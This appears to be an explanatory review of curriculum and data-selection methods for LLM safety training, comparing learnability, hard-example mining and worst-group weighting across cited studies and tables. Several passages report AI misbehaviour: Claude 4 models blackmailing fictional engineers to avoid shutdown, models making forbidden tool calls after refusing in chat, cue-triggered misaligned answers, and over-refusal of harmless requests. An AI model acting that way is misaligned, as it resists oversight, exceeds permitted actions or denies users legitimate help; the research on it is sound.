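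Unqualified professional advice is the category most like the medical example of the hypothetical chatbot. Its remaining rate of 18.7% is more than seven times the rate for illegal activity. If the training set has the same mix as the full dataset, it contains about 100 such prompts. They would get around 500 visits in total if they were spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, but only about 50 if they all fell in the hardest tenth of their stages. The paper doesn't report how difficulty varied between categories, so the curriculum could have given this category between almost none and twice its uniform share of visits.

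### Thin coverage and entrenchment

A thinly covered category has few training examples, while an entrenched behavior resists training even with many. The table shows that thinly covered categories are not always the entrenched ones. Child sexual abuse had the fewest training prompts, yet no model gave a harmful response about it with either method. Fraud had a quarter as many training prompts as privacy violations, but the curriculum removed 88% of the harmful responses about fraud and only 46% of those about privacy.

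A model can learn to refuse requests in a category with few training examples by training on other categories. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that a general signal of harm, shared across categories, is not enough to explain safety behavior. Refusals also changed when the researchers altered a model's internal activity along the part of a category's signal that is independent of the general one. Training on weapons requests could therefore strengthen the shared signal and improve answers about fraud, but leave a problem in a third category that depends on that category's own signal.

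A behavior can also look entrenched because the training data barely covers it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that all the models tested did badly on copyright, even larger ones with full safety training. The researchers think the main reason is that their own training data lacked decent examples about copyright. They then left copyright out of their safety test, so the reported harm rates exclude it.

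If thin coverage is the cause, a modest number of well-chosen examples should help. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studied safety examples that developers add when fine-tuning a model for another purpose. With 150 examples deliberately spread across harm categories, 23.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27.4% for 150 random examples. On a separate harmfulness score, where lower is better, the advantage over random selection shrank from 0.16 with 150 examples to 0.04 with 1,000, probably because a large random sample already covers most categories.

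The same approach could show which kind of problem remains after Staged-Competence. A developer could add a few hundred pairs about professional advice, train again and measure how fast the rate of harmful responses falls. A rapid fall would mean the category had lacked coverage. The existing results can't show this, because Kumar and colleagues report rates by category only at the end of training. Political campaigning was at 43.5% after ordinary DPO, but it could have fallen from 90% or from 50%.

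The starting models also limit what the experiment can show about entrenchment. All three had lost their refusal training, so much of the task was restoring a general habit of refusing. Restoring that habit may be easier than teaching a model to contradict a user's mistaken belief. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original models with their safety training intact, ordinary DPO already left harmful responses at or below 7% on every test. The curriculum's largest further improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%.

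### A fixed schedule and one that follows progress

Staged-Competence gives the hardest third of the pairs a third of the training, even if the model makes no progress on them. In that case, a progress-based curriculum would give them much less while the model was still improving on the rest, possibly as little as 1.7% with the sampling floor that Graves and colleagues used. The good results of Staged-Competence therefore don't show that a progress-based curriculum would be equally safe for the hardest pairs.

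The two kinds of curriculum can also fail in opposite ways. If the model could learn quickly from the last pairs in a stage, a progress-based curriculum would detect this and train on them more often, provided it sampled them at all. The fixed schedule would still train on most of them once or never.

The difficulty score compares one answer with two others before training begins, so it doesn't measure how slowly a behavior changes either. A model might start with an answer very close to the rejected one and correct it after a few updates, or start near the middle and never improve. The score also depends on which answer the researchers happened to sample. If a model refuses a request one time in five, the pair for that request could rank as easy or hard. The pairs with the fewest visits are therefore not necessarily the ones that involve the most entrenched behaviors.

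Ranking prompts by measured failure would come closer. Methods such as *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* do this to select the prompts that a model most often answers unsafely.

### Studies that come close to a direct test

No published study appears to weight safety data by learning progress or by p(1 − p) and then report how much unsafe behavior remains in each harm category. The closest is *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which favored harmful prompts of medium difficulty when training reasoning models with GRPO.

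They first fine-tuned each model on 100 examples of safe reasoning. They then sampled several answers to each harmful prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers for safety and usefulness. The difficulty d of a prompt is one minus its average score. The researchers discarded the easiest tenth of the prompts and sampled the others with a probability proportional to:

exp(−(d − d*)² / (2s²))

Here, d* is the average difficulty of the remaining prompts and s is the standard deviation of their difficulty. A prompt two standard deviations harder than average gets 14% of the weight of an average one, and a prompt three standard deviations harder gets 1%. The researchers made this selection only once, so a prompt they left out could not return when the model improved.

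The average reward rose and then settled when training used the selected prompts, but it never settled with randomly chosen ones. This supports the claim that medium difficulty makes training more stable. But the two runs used different prompts, so their rewards don't show which model became safer. The model trained on random prompts has no published safety scores.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 98.4% of the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, up from 53.2%. Ordinary GRPO, with a single reward for safety, reached 99.2% on the same test but did worse on most others. The method differed from ordinary GRPO in several ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the selection. They are also averages over whole benchmarks, which could hide poor results in a category that the selection had mostly removed.

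Other safety projects use simpler versions of the same filter. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) drops all prompts with a difficulty score of 0 or 1, because they produce zero advantage in GRPO. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), which trains a guard model to classify risky requests and rewrite them, excludes requests for which either all or none of the rewrites improved on the original. It then adds 10,000 examples that needed more safety training, including about 3,000 clearly harmful requests that the model had misclassified. These make up more than 40% of the final dataset, so the training still covers many of the model's known failures.

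The best evidence that such choices can have uneven side effects comes from supervised fine-tuning. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of about 300,000 examples, including code, mathematics, general advice and refusals. They compared several rules for choosing a tenth of the data by token count. One rule favored high-loss examples, which the model currently predicted worst. A balanced rule favored high-quality examples but penalized departures from the original mix of topics, styles and refusals.

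| Choice of examples | Task score | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Balanced | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

Choosing examples by loss raised the task score, but the model refused fewer harmful requests and agreed more often with users' mistakes. The sycophancy probably increased because the high-loss data contained 31% more examples in which the answer accepted the user's premise. This difference can't be detected from the loss alone.

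Zeng and colleagues' balanced rule reached the highest task score of the three while keeping both safety measures close to those of random selection. As a safeguard, a safety curriculum could use a similar penalty to keep each unsafe behavior's share of the training close to its share of the data, and still choose the most learnable prompts within each behavior. The evidence for this is indirect, because high loss is not the same as learning progress and Zeng and colleagues didn't divide harmful requests into categories.

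## Safety training on the prompts that fail most often

A trainer can keep difficult prompts in training by selecting those the model fails on most often. Computer vision researchers call this hard-example mining and use it to focus training on images the model currently misclassifies. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* applies the idea to harmful requests and compares it with random selection.

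The researchers took 5,000 adversarial prompts, mostly harmful requests disguised as role-play, and sampled 64 rollouts per prompt from two Llama models that already had safety training. Three safety classifiers labeled each rollout by majority vote. A prompt's *harmful rate* is the share of its rollouts labeled harmful, or one minus the safe rate.

| Rollouts labeled harmful | Prompts, 8B model | Prompts, 3B model |
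|---|---|---|
| None of 64 | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Some | 2,388 | 2,488 |
| All 64 | 5 | 8 |

Only the prompts in the middle row were eligible for training. The method is supervised, so it needs a safe rollout to use as a target. Prompts with no safe rollout were excluded, but this matters little here because they make up at most 0.2% of the total. Even a prompt that gets a safe answer 5% of the time has only a 4% chance of getting none in 64 attempts. The researchers suggest that a stronger model could write safe answers for the excluded prompts.

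One copy of each model was trained on the hardest half of the eligible prompts, starting with the hardest, and another was trained on a random half. A prompt that appeared in both halves had the same target answer, so the copies differed only in the choice and order of prompts. Two more copies were trained on the same harmful prompts, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table shows each copy's attack success rate on WildJailbreak and how often it refused harmless prompts of that kind.

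| Training prompts | 8B: attacks | 8B: refusals | 3B: attacks | 3B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

When the training data included harmless prompts, training on the hardest half led to 35% fewer successful attacks than training on a random half for the 8B model, and 50% fewer for the 3B model. Without harmless prompts, the attack success rate with the hardest half was one percentage point lower for the 8B model and slightly higher for the 3B model, where almost no attacks succeeded with either half.

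On a second test, WildGuardMix, training on the hardest half also worked better than training on the random half when harmless prompts were included. The attack success rate was 2.9% versus 4.4% for the 8B model and 1.8% versus 3.8% for the 3B model. But the original 8B model's rate was only 3.2%, so training on the random half with harmless prompts made it worse. The researchers used a single random seed. They report averages over each test, so the results don't show whether the prompts that failed most often before training improved as much as the rest.

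### Hardest or most learnable

The harmful rate h and the safe rate p add up to one, so a prompt's learnability is h(1 − h). For harmful rates below 0.5, ranking prompts by failure and ranking them by learnability give the same order. The two rules differ only in how they treat prompts above 0.5, and the eligible prompts included few of those:

| Harmful rate | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
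| 80% or more | 115 | 116 |
| 60–80% | 124 | 174 |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 |
| 20–40% | 370 | 406 |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 |
| 5–10% | 502 | 465 |
| Under 5% | 741 | 700 |

The 40–60% band includes prompts on both sides of 0.5, so the number of prompts above 0.5 is between 239 and 436 for the 8B model, or 10% to 18% of the eligible prompts. For the 3B model, it is between 290 and 557, or 12% to 22%.

Even most of these prompts would be in both the hardest half and the most learnable half. On the 8B model, the hardest half included every prompt with a harmful rate above about 0.09. Of those prompts, the most learnable half would exclude only the ones with a rate above about 0.91, of which there are at most 115. On either model, the two halves would share at least 90% of their prompts. The experiment is good evidence against spending much of the budget on nearly solved prompts, but it provides very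 little evidence about whether ranking by failure is better than ranking by learnability.

On models like these, a curriculum that selected the more learnable half of the prompts would leave out few hard prompts, but those would be the ones on which the model fails most often. On a model without refusal training, ranking by learnability could differ much more from ranking by failure rate. If most prompts have harmful rates above 0.5, the two rankings are nearly opposite.

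The rules would also differ more if prompts were sampled in proportion to each score instead of by selecting half the pool. Sampling by learnability would give a prompt with a harmful rate of 0.95 about a fifth of the weight of a prompt at 0.5, while sampling by failure would give it nearly twice the weight. A more direct test could be to train one copy of the model on the 115 prompts with harmful rates of at least 80% and another on 115 prompts from the 40–60% band.

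Evidence from reasoning tasks suggests that prompts a model often fails at first can be useful because they stay learnable for longer. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models with GRPO on the 10% of examples that the base model failed most often. Performance rose by up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy examples. The models kept both succeeding and failing on the hard examples throughout training, but soon succeeded every time on the easy ones.

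### The cost in refused harmless requests

Training on the hardest half also made the models refuse more harmless requests. With harmless prompts mixed in, the 8B model refused 49.0% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts after training on the hardest half and 30.0% after training on a random half. The figures for the 3B model were 66.2% and 52.4%. Part of the safety advantage may therefore come from the models being more likely to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak.

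A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Adding harmless prompts to the random half raised the 8B model's attack success rate from 3.1% to 7.9% and lowered its refusal rate from 78.6% to 30.0%. If smaller amounts of harmless data gave results on a straight line between those points, a model trained on the random half would have a 6.0% attack success rate at a refusal rate of 49.0%. The model trained on the hardest half had 5.1% at that refusal rate, so its advantage shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 0.9. The same calculation for the 3B model reduces the advantage from 3.4 points to 1.3. The true trade-off might not be a straight line, so the remaining advantages are uncertain too.

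The researchers suggest that the easier harmful prompts in the random half teach the model to make finer distinctions. Their choice of harmless prompts may also matter. They kept any harmless prompt that the model answered at least once in four attempts and did not favor those it refused most often, so the hardest-half training combined difficult harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to refuse everything if all the training prompts are harmful, because a stock refusal always earns a high reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* reports that when training used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly stopped rising, answers became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests. The paper's method adds ordinary requests and ambiguous ones that only sound dangerous, and scores the answers to both for usefulness. Beacon,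 Chen and colleagues' method, uses a minimum in its reward for harmless prompts so that a high safety score can't make up for a useless answer.

### Updating failure rates during training

A harmful rate measured once becomes outdated as the model learns. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps it current while training one model to attack and another to defend itself. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and a rewrite succeeds if the defender answers a harmful request unsafely or refuses a harmless one. DACE stores successful rewrites and replays some of them in the defender's later training.

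Like MoPPS, DACE draws a random value from each prompt's beta distribution, but it replays the prompts with the highest values instead of those closest to 0.5. Its estimate of how often an attack works is:

threat = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

Here, s counts the replays in which the attack worked and f counts those in which it failed. A new entry starts with s = 1 and f = 0. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by a decay factor (0.9 by default) so that older results count for less. It deletes an entry when the threat is below 0.45 and s + f is greater than 2.

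This rule can delete attacks that still work. If a new attack fails in the next two rounds, s falls to 0.81 and f rises to 1.9, so the threat is 0.38 and DACE removes the entry. An attack that still succeeds 30% of the time has a 49% chance of failing twice in a row. Once removed, it is no longer replayed, though the attacker may rediscover it.

If an attack always works and DACE replays it every round, s approaches 10 and the threat approaches 92%, so DACE will keep choosing it. But DACE trains the defender with GRPO, which provides no learning signal on a prompt when every rollout earns the same low reward. Such a prompt can therefore keep using the replay budget without improving the defender, unless the trainer also supplies a written safe answer.

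### Giving more weight to the worst group

Worst-group weighting applies the same idea to whole categories. The trainer divides the data into groups, measures the average loss on each, and gives more weight to groups whose loss stays high. The usual update is:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × loss)

The trainer then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The parameter η controls how quickly the weights change. The aim is to minimize the loss on whichever group is currently worst, instead of the average loss.

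The hypothetical chatbot shows how this differs from following progress. The table shows two updates, starting from the chatbot's unsafe rates after the evenly split first round. The loss is the unsafe rate, and η is 2.

| Step | Weapons | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate after round 1 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Old weight × e^(2 × unsafe rate) | 0.50 × 2.23 = 1.11 | 0.50 × 3.25 = 1.63 |
| Share of round 2 | 41% | 59% |
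| Unsafe rate after round 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Old weight × e^(2 × unsafe rate) | 0.41 × 1.78 = 0.72 | 0.59 × 3.18 = 1.89 |
| Share of round 3 | 28% | 72% |

The progress-based curriculum gave medicine only 5% of round 2. After four rounds, worst-group weighting reduces the unsafe rate on medicine to 55%, compared with 58% under that curriculum. The difference is small because medicine responds so weakly to training. But the rate on weapons is 20% instead of 4%, so the average is 37% instead of 31%. A developer should prefer worst-group weighting only if three points on medicine matter more to them than 16 on weapons.

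Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied worst-group weighting to preference training in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. (Their method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.) They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to predict the most common survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's respondents as a group. The method gave more weight to the two groups on which the model initially did worst, and it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group.

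In tests on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues also compared worst-group weighting with importance sampling, which gives small groups more weight to make up for their size. Importance sampling helped when the groups differed only in size, but worst-group weighting did clearly better when some groups were also harder to learn. This matters for safety data because a category can have plenty of examples and still be hard to learn. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance, and they describe a version that balances worst-group and average performance.

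Every pair starts with the same DPO loss, so the group with the highest loss is the one whose loss has fallen least. Weighting groups by this loss is therefore close to the reverse of a progress-based curriculum. It would give more weight to an unsafe behavior that is slow to change, but also to a group that the model already handled well. A safety trainer could avoid this by using the measured unsafe rate as the loss.

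### Worst-group weighting since 2025

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the method to safety examples to make a model's safety training survive later fine-tuning on partly harmful user data. They simulated such fine-tuning and labeled a safety example "vulnerable" if the model's answer to it turned from safe to harmful at least once. During the real safety training, a sampler favored whichever group, vulnerable or not, currently had the higher loss. They also trained the model to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters.

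To test the result, they fine-tuned a Llama model on a sentiment-classification task with 10% harmful data mixed in, then measured how often it answered harmful requests.

| Safety training before the fine-tuning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 32.9% |
| New method, vulnerable examples only | 29.3% |
| New method, other examples only | 34.0% |
| New method, groups weighted by inverse size | 28.6% |
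| New method without groups | 26.4% |
| Full method | 20.0% |

Training only on the vulnerable examples was much worse than shifting between the groups as their losses changed. This suggests that a safety trainer should favor the weakest group while still training on the others. However, vulnerable examples are those the model easily forgets, which may not be the ones it was slow to learn.

In reinforcement learning, the group with the highest loss may not be the one with the most failures. Panaganti and colleagues first tested their method on MATH, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. In their main experiments, they grouped problems by how often the model found at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Early in training, the method gave more weight to problems the model could already solve some of the time than to the more numerous unsolved ones. The smallest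 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, finished training with about 45% of the problems still in the group with the lowest success rate.

The loss they used probably explains this. It comes from GRPO's training objective, in which a group of rollouts that are all wrong has zero advantages and so adds almost nothing to the loss. The method multiplies each group's advantages by its weight, so a larger weight leaves zero advantages at zero. A safety trainer who copied this design could believe that it prioritized the worst behavior when it actually prioritized learnable prompts.

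Other adaptive weighting methods favor learnable categories by design. *SPARD* (2026) raises the weight of data categories linked to goals with high "learning potential". It gives less weight to a category whose answers all earn similar rewards, including any category where all the answers are unsafe.

### When the worst group cannot improve

The main objection to worst-group weighting is that one group can use up nearly all of the training budget. Suppose a model has ten unsafe behaviors that start with equal weights. One has an unsafe rate of 0.58 that training can't reduce, and the other nine have rates of 0.05. With η at 2, the stuck behavior has more than 99% of the weight after seven updates. If it is as unresponsive as the math problems that stayed unlearned despite correct samples, nearly all training from then on is wasted.

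Errors in the data cause the same problem. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that methods favoring high-loss examples perform worse when the data is noisy or corrupted. The workshop paper *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) shows why. After the researchers mislabeled 10% of the images in three datasets, most of the highest-loss images were mislabeled, and training on the highest-loss images worked far worse than training on random ones.

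In the self-mined experiment, judging errors probably affected the easiest prompts more than the hardest. If the judges wrongly labeled 0.5% of safe answers as harmful, a prompt that the model always answered safely would have a 27% chance of at least one harmful label in 64 rollouts. One such label would put the prompt in the eligible pool, near the bottom of the ranking. Ranking by failure filters out these errors, but it favors prompts whose safe answers the judges consistently mislabel.

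One response is to drop the hardest examples. *DORO* (2021) treats a fixed share of the highest-loss examples as likely outliers and minimizes the worst-case loss on the rest. Dropping the hardest 5% of the 8B model's eligible prompts would remove 119 prompts, including all 115 with a harmful rate of at least 80%. Unless most of those labels are wrong, a safety trainer would be discarding the prompts on which the model most needs correction.

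*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) takes a less drastic approach, keeping the group weights within a set distance of each group's share of the training data. If that limit is 0.1, the stuck behavior in the example can never have more than 20% of the weight. A separate term handles wrong or disputed preference labels, so they needn't be treated as a hard group. The convergence guarantee depends on the smallest group, and halving its bound on the error takes about 16 times as many examples. The guarantee would therefore offer little protection for a safety category with only a few dozen prompts.

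A third approach subtracts the part of the loss that training can't remove. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, select examples by this reducible loss. On a million clothing images collected from the web, their method needed 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling and reached 2% higher accuracy. For groups, the corresponding quantity is regret:

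regret = current loss − lowest achievable loss

Suppose a judge wrongly rates a quarter of safe medical answers as unsafe. The measured unsafe rate on medicine is 0.30 but can't fall below 0.25, so the regret is 0.05. The rate on weapons is 0.15 and could fall to zero, so the regret is 0.15. Weighting by loss favors medicine, while weighting by regret favors weapons, where training can lower the measured rate by more.

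*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example with two unequally noisy groups, where minimizing the worst loss leaves a worst regret of 0.21 and minimizing regret directly leaves 0.03. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, prove that for some regression problems, minimizing the worst-case loss is far from optimal, while minimizing the worst regret achieves the best possible rate. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) offers a way to get the same protection against noise with less computation when there are many groups.

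For safety training, however, regret has the same weakness as learning progress. If the model can't unlearn a behavior with the available data, the lowest achievable unsafe rate is high and the regret is close to zero. The same happens when the judge wrongly labels harmless answers as unsafe. Before letting a regret-based curriculum reduce a group's weight, a developer should read a sample of the answers to see whether they are harmless or could hurt someone.

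## Unsafe behavior that remains or returns after training prompts look solved

A learnability-driven curriculum also trains less on prompts that the model nearly always answers safely. A prompt answered safely 98% of the time gets only 8% as much training as one answered safely 50% of the time. This saves computation, but it is harmless only if the model also behaves safely on similar requests in other settings, and continues to do so after later training.

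Both assumptions can fail under ordinary training. The experiments below show what a developer could miss by treating a high safe rate on the training prompts as proof that a behavior is gone. None of them used a curriculum based on progress or learnability, so such a curriculum did not cause the failures.

### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out when given tools, such as functions for sending money or opening patient records. They wrote 384 harmful requests in three versions: a chat message, a request with tools available, and a more insistent request with tools. A program then checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as placing an order without the required approval.

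| Model | Requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate doesn't mean it chose its actions well.

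The chat and tool versions differ in wording as well as in the availability of tools, because the tool requests name specific tools. Each request ran only once in chat, so the model might not have refused some of them a second time. Compared with neutral standing instructions, ones with safety reminders cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

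Gupta and colleagues traced part of the gap to an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

A curriculum with only the chat versions would count the refused requests as solved. If the tool versions were included as separate prompts, the same curriculum might favor them. About half of the requests that Qwen refused in chat led to unsafe calls when it had tools, so if each of those tool prompts draws a mix of safe and unsafe calls, its learnability is close to the maximum. The developer's choice of prompts can therefore matter more here than the rule for weighting them.

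Training on chat refusals sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which training without any tool calls also affected whether models called a tool for a harmful request. This worked in three cases, but the recipe did not transfer cleanly to every model, and each model was trained only once. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar gap between what current frontier models refuse in chat and what they do when controlling robots.

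Chat-only training seems to have caused problems in commercial models too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

One experiment kept the harmful user requests from this training but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the request, the model improved somewhat faster on tests of agents' behavior than with the original chat prompts alone. A prompt that looks solved can therefore still improve a model if the developer changes the tools and instructions that accompany it.

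### Passing a test but not an audit

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations similar to the tests. These tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios that give the model a chance to do something unethical, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. The researchers compared this with training on chats in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior on the honeypot tests |
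|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, model declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, model declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on honeypots similar to the tests nearly eliminated misbehavior on those tests, but did not reduce it in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

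A curriculum that measured only honeypot performance would have stopped training on these prompts at a safe rate of 99%, even though the broader problem remained. More training on them might not have helped, since 85 million tokens of honeypots improved audit results less than 3 million tokens of advice did.

The second and third rows of the table also show a weakness in the safe rate. The model declined every opportunity to misbehave in both datasets, so a judge that checked only its actions would have given both a perfect score. Yet training on answers with better reasons removed most of the remaining misbehavior.

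The result was similar for the advice data, where Claude revised each draft answer before training to follow the company's written principles more closely. Without this step, misbehavior on the honeypots was 19% instead of about 1%. Many of the unrevised answers were probably harmless. If so, a curriculum with a safe-or-unsafe reward would have dropped their prompts as solved, even though they were very useful once the answers were revised.

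Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on older and smaller Claude models, and they warn that other companies might not get the same results. Their audit also covered only situations its designers had anticipated.

### Unsafe answers that depend on a cue

Sometimes a model looks safe because the test leaves out a cue that brings the unsafe behavior back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models trained to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

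The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On a standard set of questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With an instruction to format its answers like Python code, the rate was 22.3%. The learnability of this behavior would be at most 0.004 on the standard questions but 0.17 with the formatting instruction.

The cue can be part of the topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

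Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good chat answers. This corrective training nearly removed the misbehavior. When given the coding instruction, the model still misbehaved in 0.41% of its answers, about ten times as often as without it. The original GPT-4o never misbehaved on the same test.

A rate this low is hard to detect even with the right cue. Eight samples have a 3% chance of containing at least one misaligned answer, and a developer would need about 730 samples for a 95% chance.

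### Safe answers that disappear after more training

The second assumption, that a solved behavior stays solved, can fail because developers and their customers often fine-tune a model after its safety training. This can undo some of the correction even when the new data is harmless.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a question-answering task, one after the other, in both orders. The safety tasks included recognizing toxic statements and answering questions without relying on stereotypes. Across nine pairs of tasks, accuracy on the safety task fell by an average of 18 percentage points when the question-answering task came second, while accuracy on the question-answering task fell by only four when the safety task came second.

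The losses were uneven across demographic groups. After training on one set of common-sense questions, accuracy on toxic and harmless statements about the worst-affected group fell ten points more than the average. The ranking of groups by size of loss was fairly consistent across later tasks.

Ung and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by how sharply the loss rises when the model's parameters change. If the model has reached a minimum of the loss on a safety task, later training increases that loss by approximately no more than

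½ × ρ × ‖Δθ‖²

Here, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and ρ is the largest curvature of the loss at the minimum. If ρ is ten times as large for one behavior as for another, the same change in parameters can increase the first behavior's loss up to ten times as much. Two behaviors can therefore have the same safe rate at the end of training but very different chances of returning.

Two of the three safety tasks had much higher curvature than the question-answering tasks, and higher curvature was associated with more forgetting. But the analysis covered only six tasks. Most required answers in a fixed format, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from the model learning a new format instead of becoming less safe.

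### Which examples the model forgets first

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen and colleagues labeled a safety example vulnerable if the model's answer turned harmful in any test during later fine-tuning. About twice as many examples failed when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when none was. Many of the same examples failed in each case, and also when the fine-tuning task changed from classifying sentiment to solving math problems or sorting news stories.

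The vulnerable examples were often types that were rare in the safety data, and changes to the model's parameters affected its loss on them more. Chen and colleagues think the model probably didn't learn these examples well enough during safety training, even though it answered them safely at the end.

The "forgotten" label can't fully separate forgetting from incomplete learning. Suppose a model always has a 90% chance of answering a prompt safely, and each test samples one answer. The prompt will probably pass the first test, but there is then a 65% chance that at least one of the next ten tests produces a harmful answer. The prompt would count as forgotten even though the model's behavior had not changed. Sampling several answers in every test, including the first, would help distinguish the two.

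The safety training in this analysis treated all examples equally, yet it left some behaviors more fragile than others. A learnability-driven curriculum could make this worse if it stopped training on a prompt as soon as the model began to answer it safely, but the experiment did not test this.

### Refusals that are quick to learn and quick to lose

Fast progress can be misleading. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared training on fixed refusals, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, with training on answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. Models learned fixed refusals almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, as quickly as they learned to answer every harmful request with an unrelated sentence.

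The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions without any safety data. They also ran a version with DPO, comparing the dataset's preference pairs with pairs built from the model's more natural safe answers. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests before and after the later fine-tuning.

| Model and safety training | Standard answers: before | After | Natural answers: before | After |
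|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.1% | 75.4% | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | 66.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, DPO | 7.6% | 48.5% | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Mistral looked almost perfectly safe after DPO with the standard pairs, but three quarters of its answers were harmful after the later fine-tuning. Vicuna was less safe to begin with but ended up safer than Mistral. So a high safe rate at the end of safety training is a poor predictor of how much of that safety will last.

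Natural answers led to a lower final rate of harmful answers than standard answers did in all six comparisons. In three of them, however, the rate rose by more percentage points with natural answers. Some of the advantage came from a safer starting point, so the evidence that natural answers slow forgetting is mixed.

A curriculum that measures progress by the fall in loss could favor training on fixed refusals, which is the more brittle kind. In a small test, fixed refusals produced gradients about eight times as large as natural answers to the same prompts did. Given both kinds of data, such a curriculum would probably start with the fixed refusals, because the loss falls faster on them, and move on once the model had memorized the wording.

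### When safety training lasts

Later training doesn't always undo safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train four models on tasks with simulated tools, first for safety and then for helpfulness. Most requests were legitimate but could cause harm if the agent acted carelessly.

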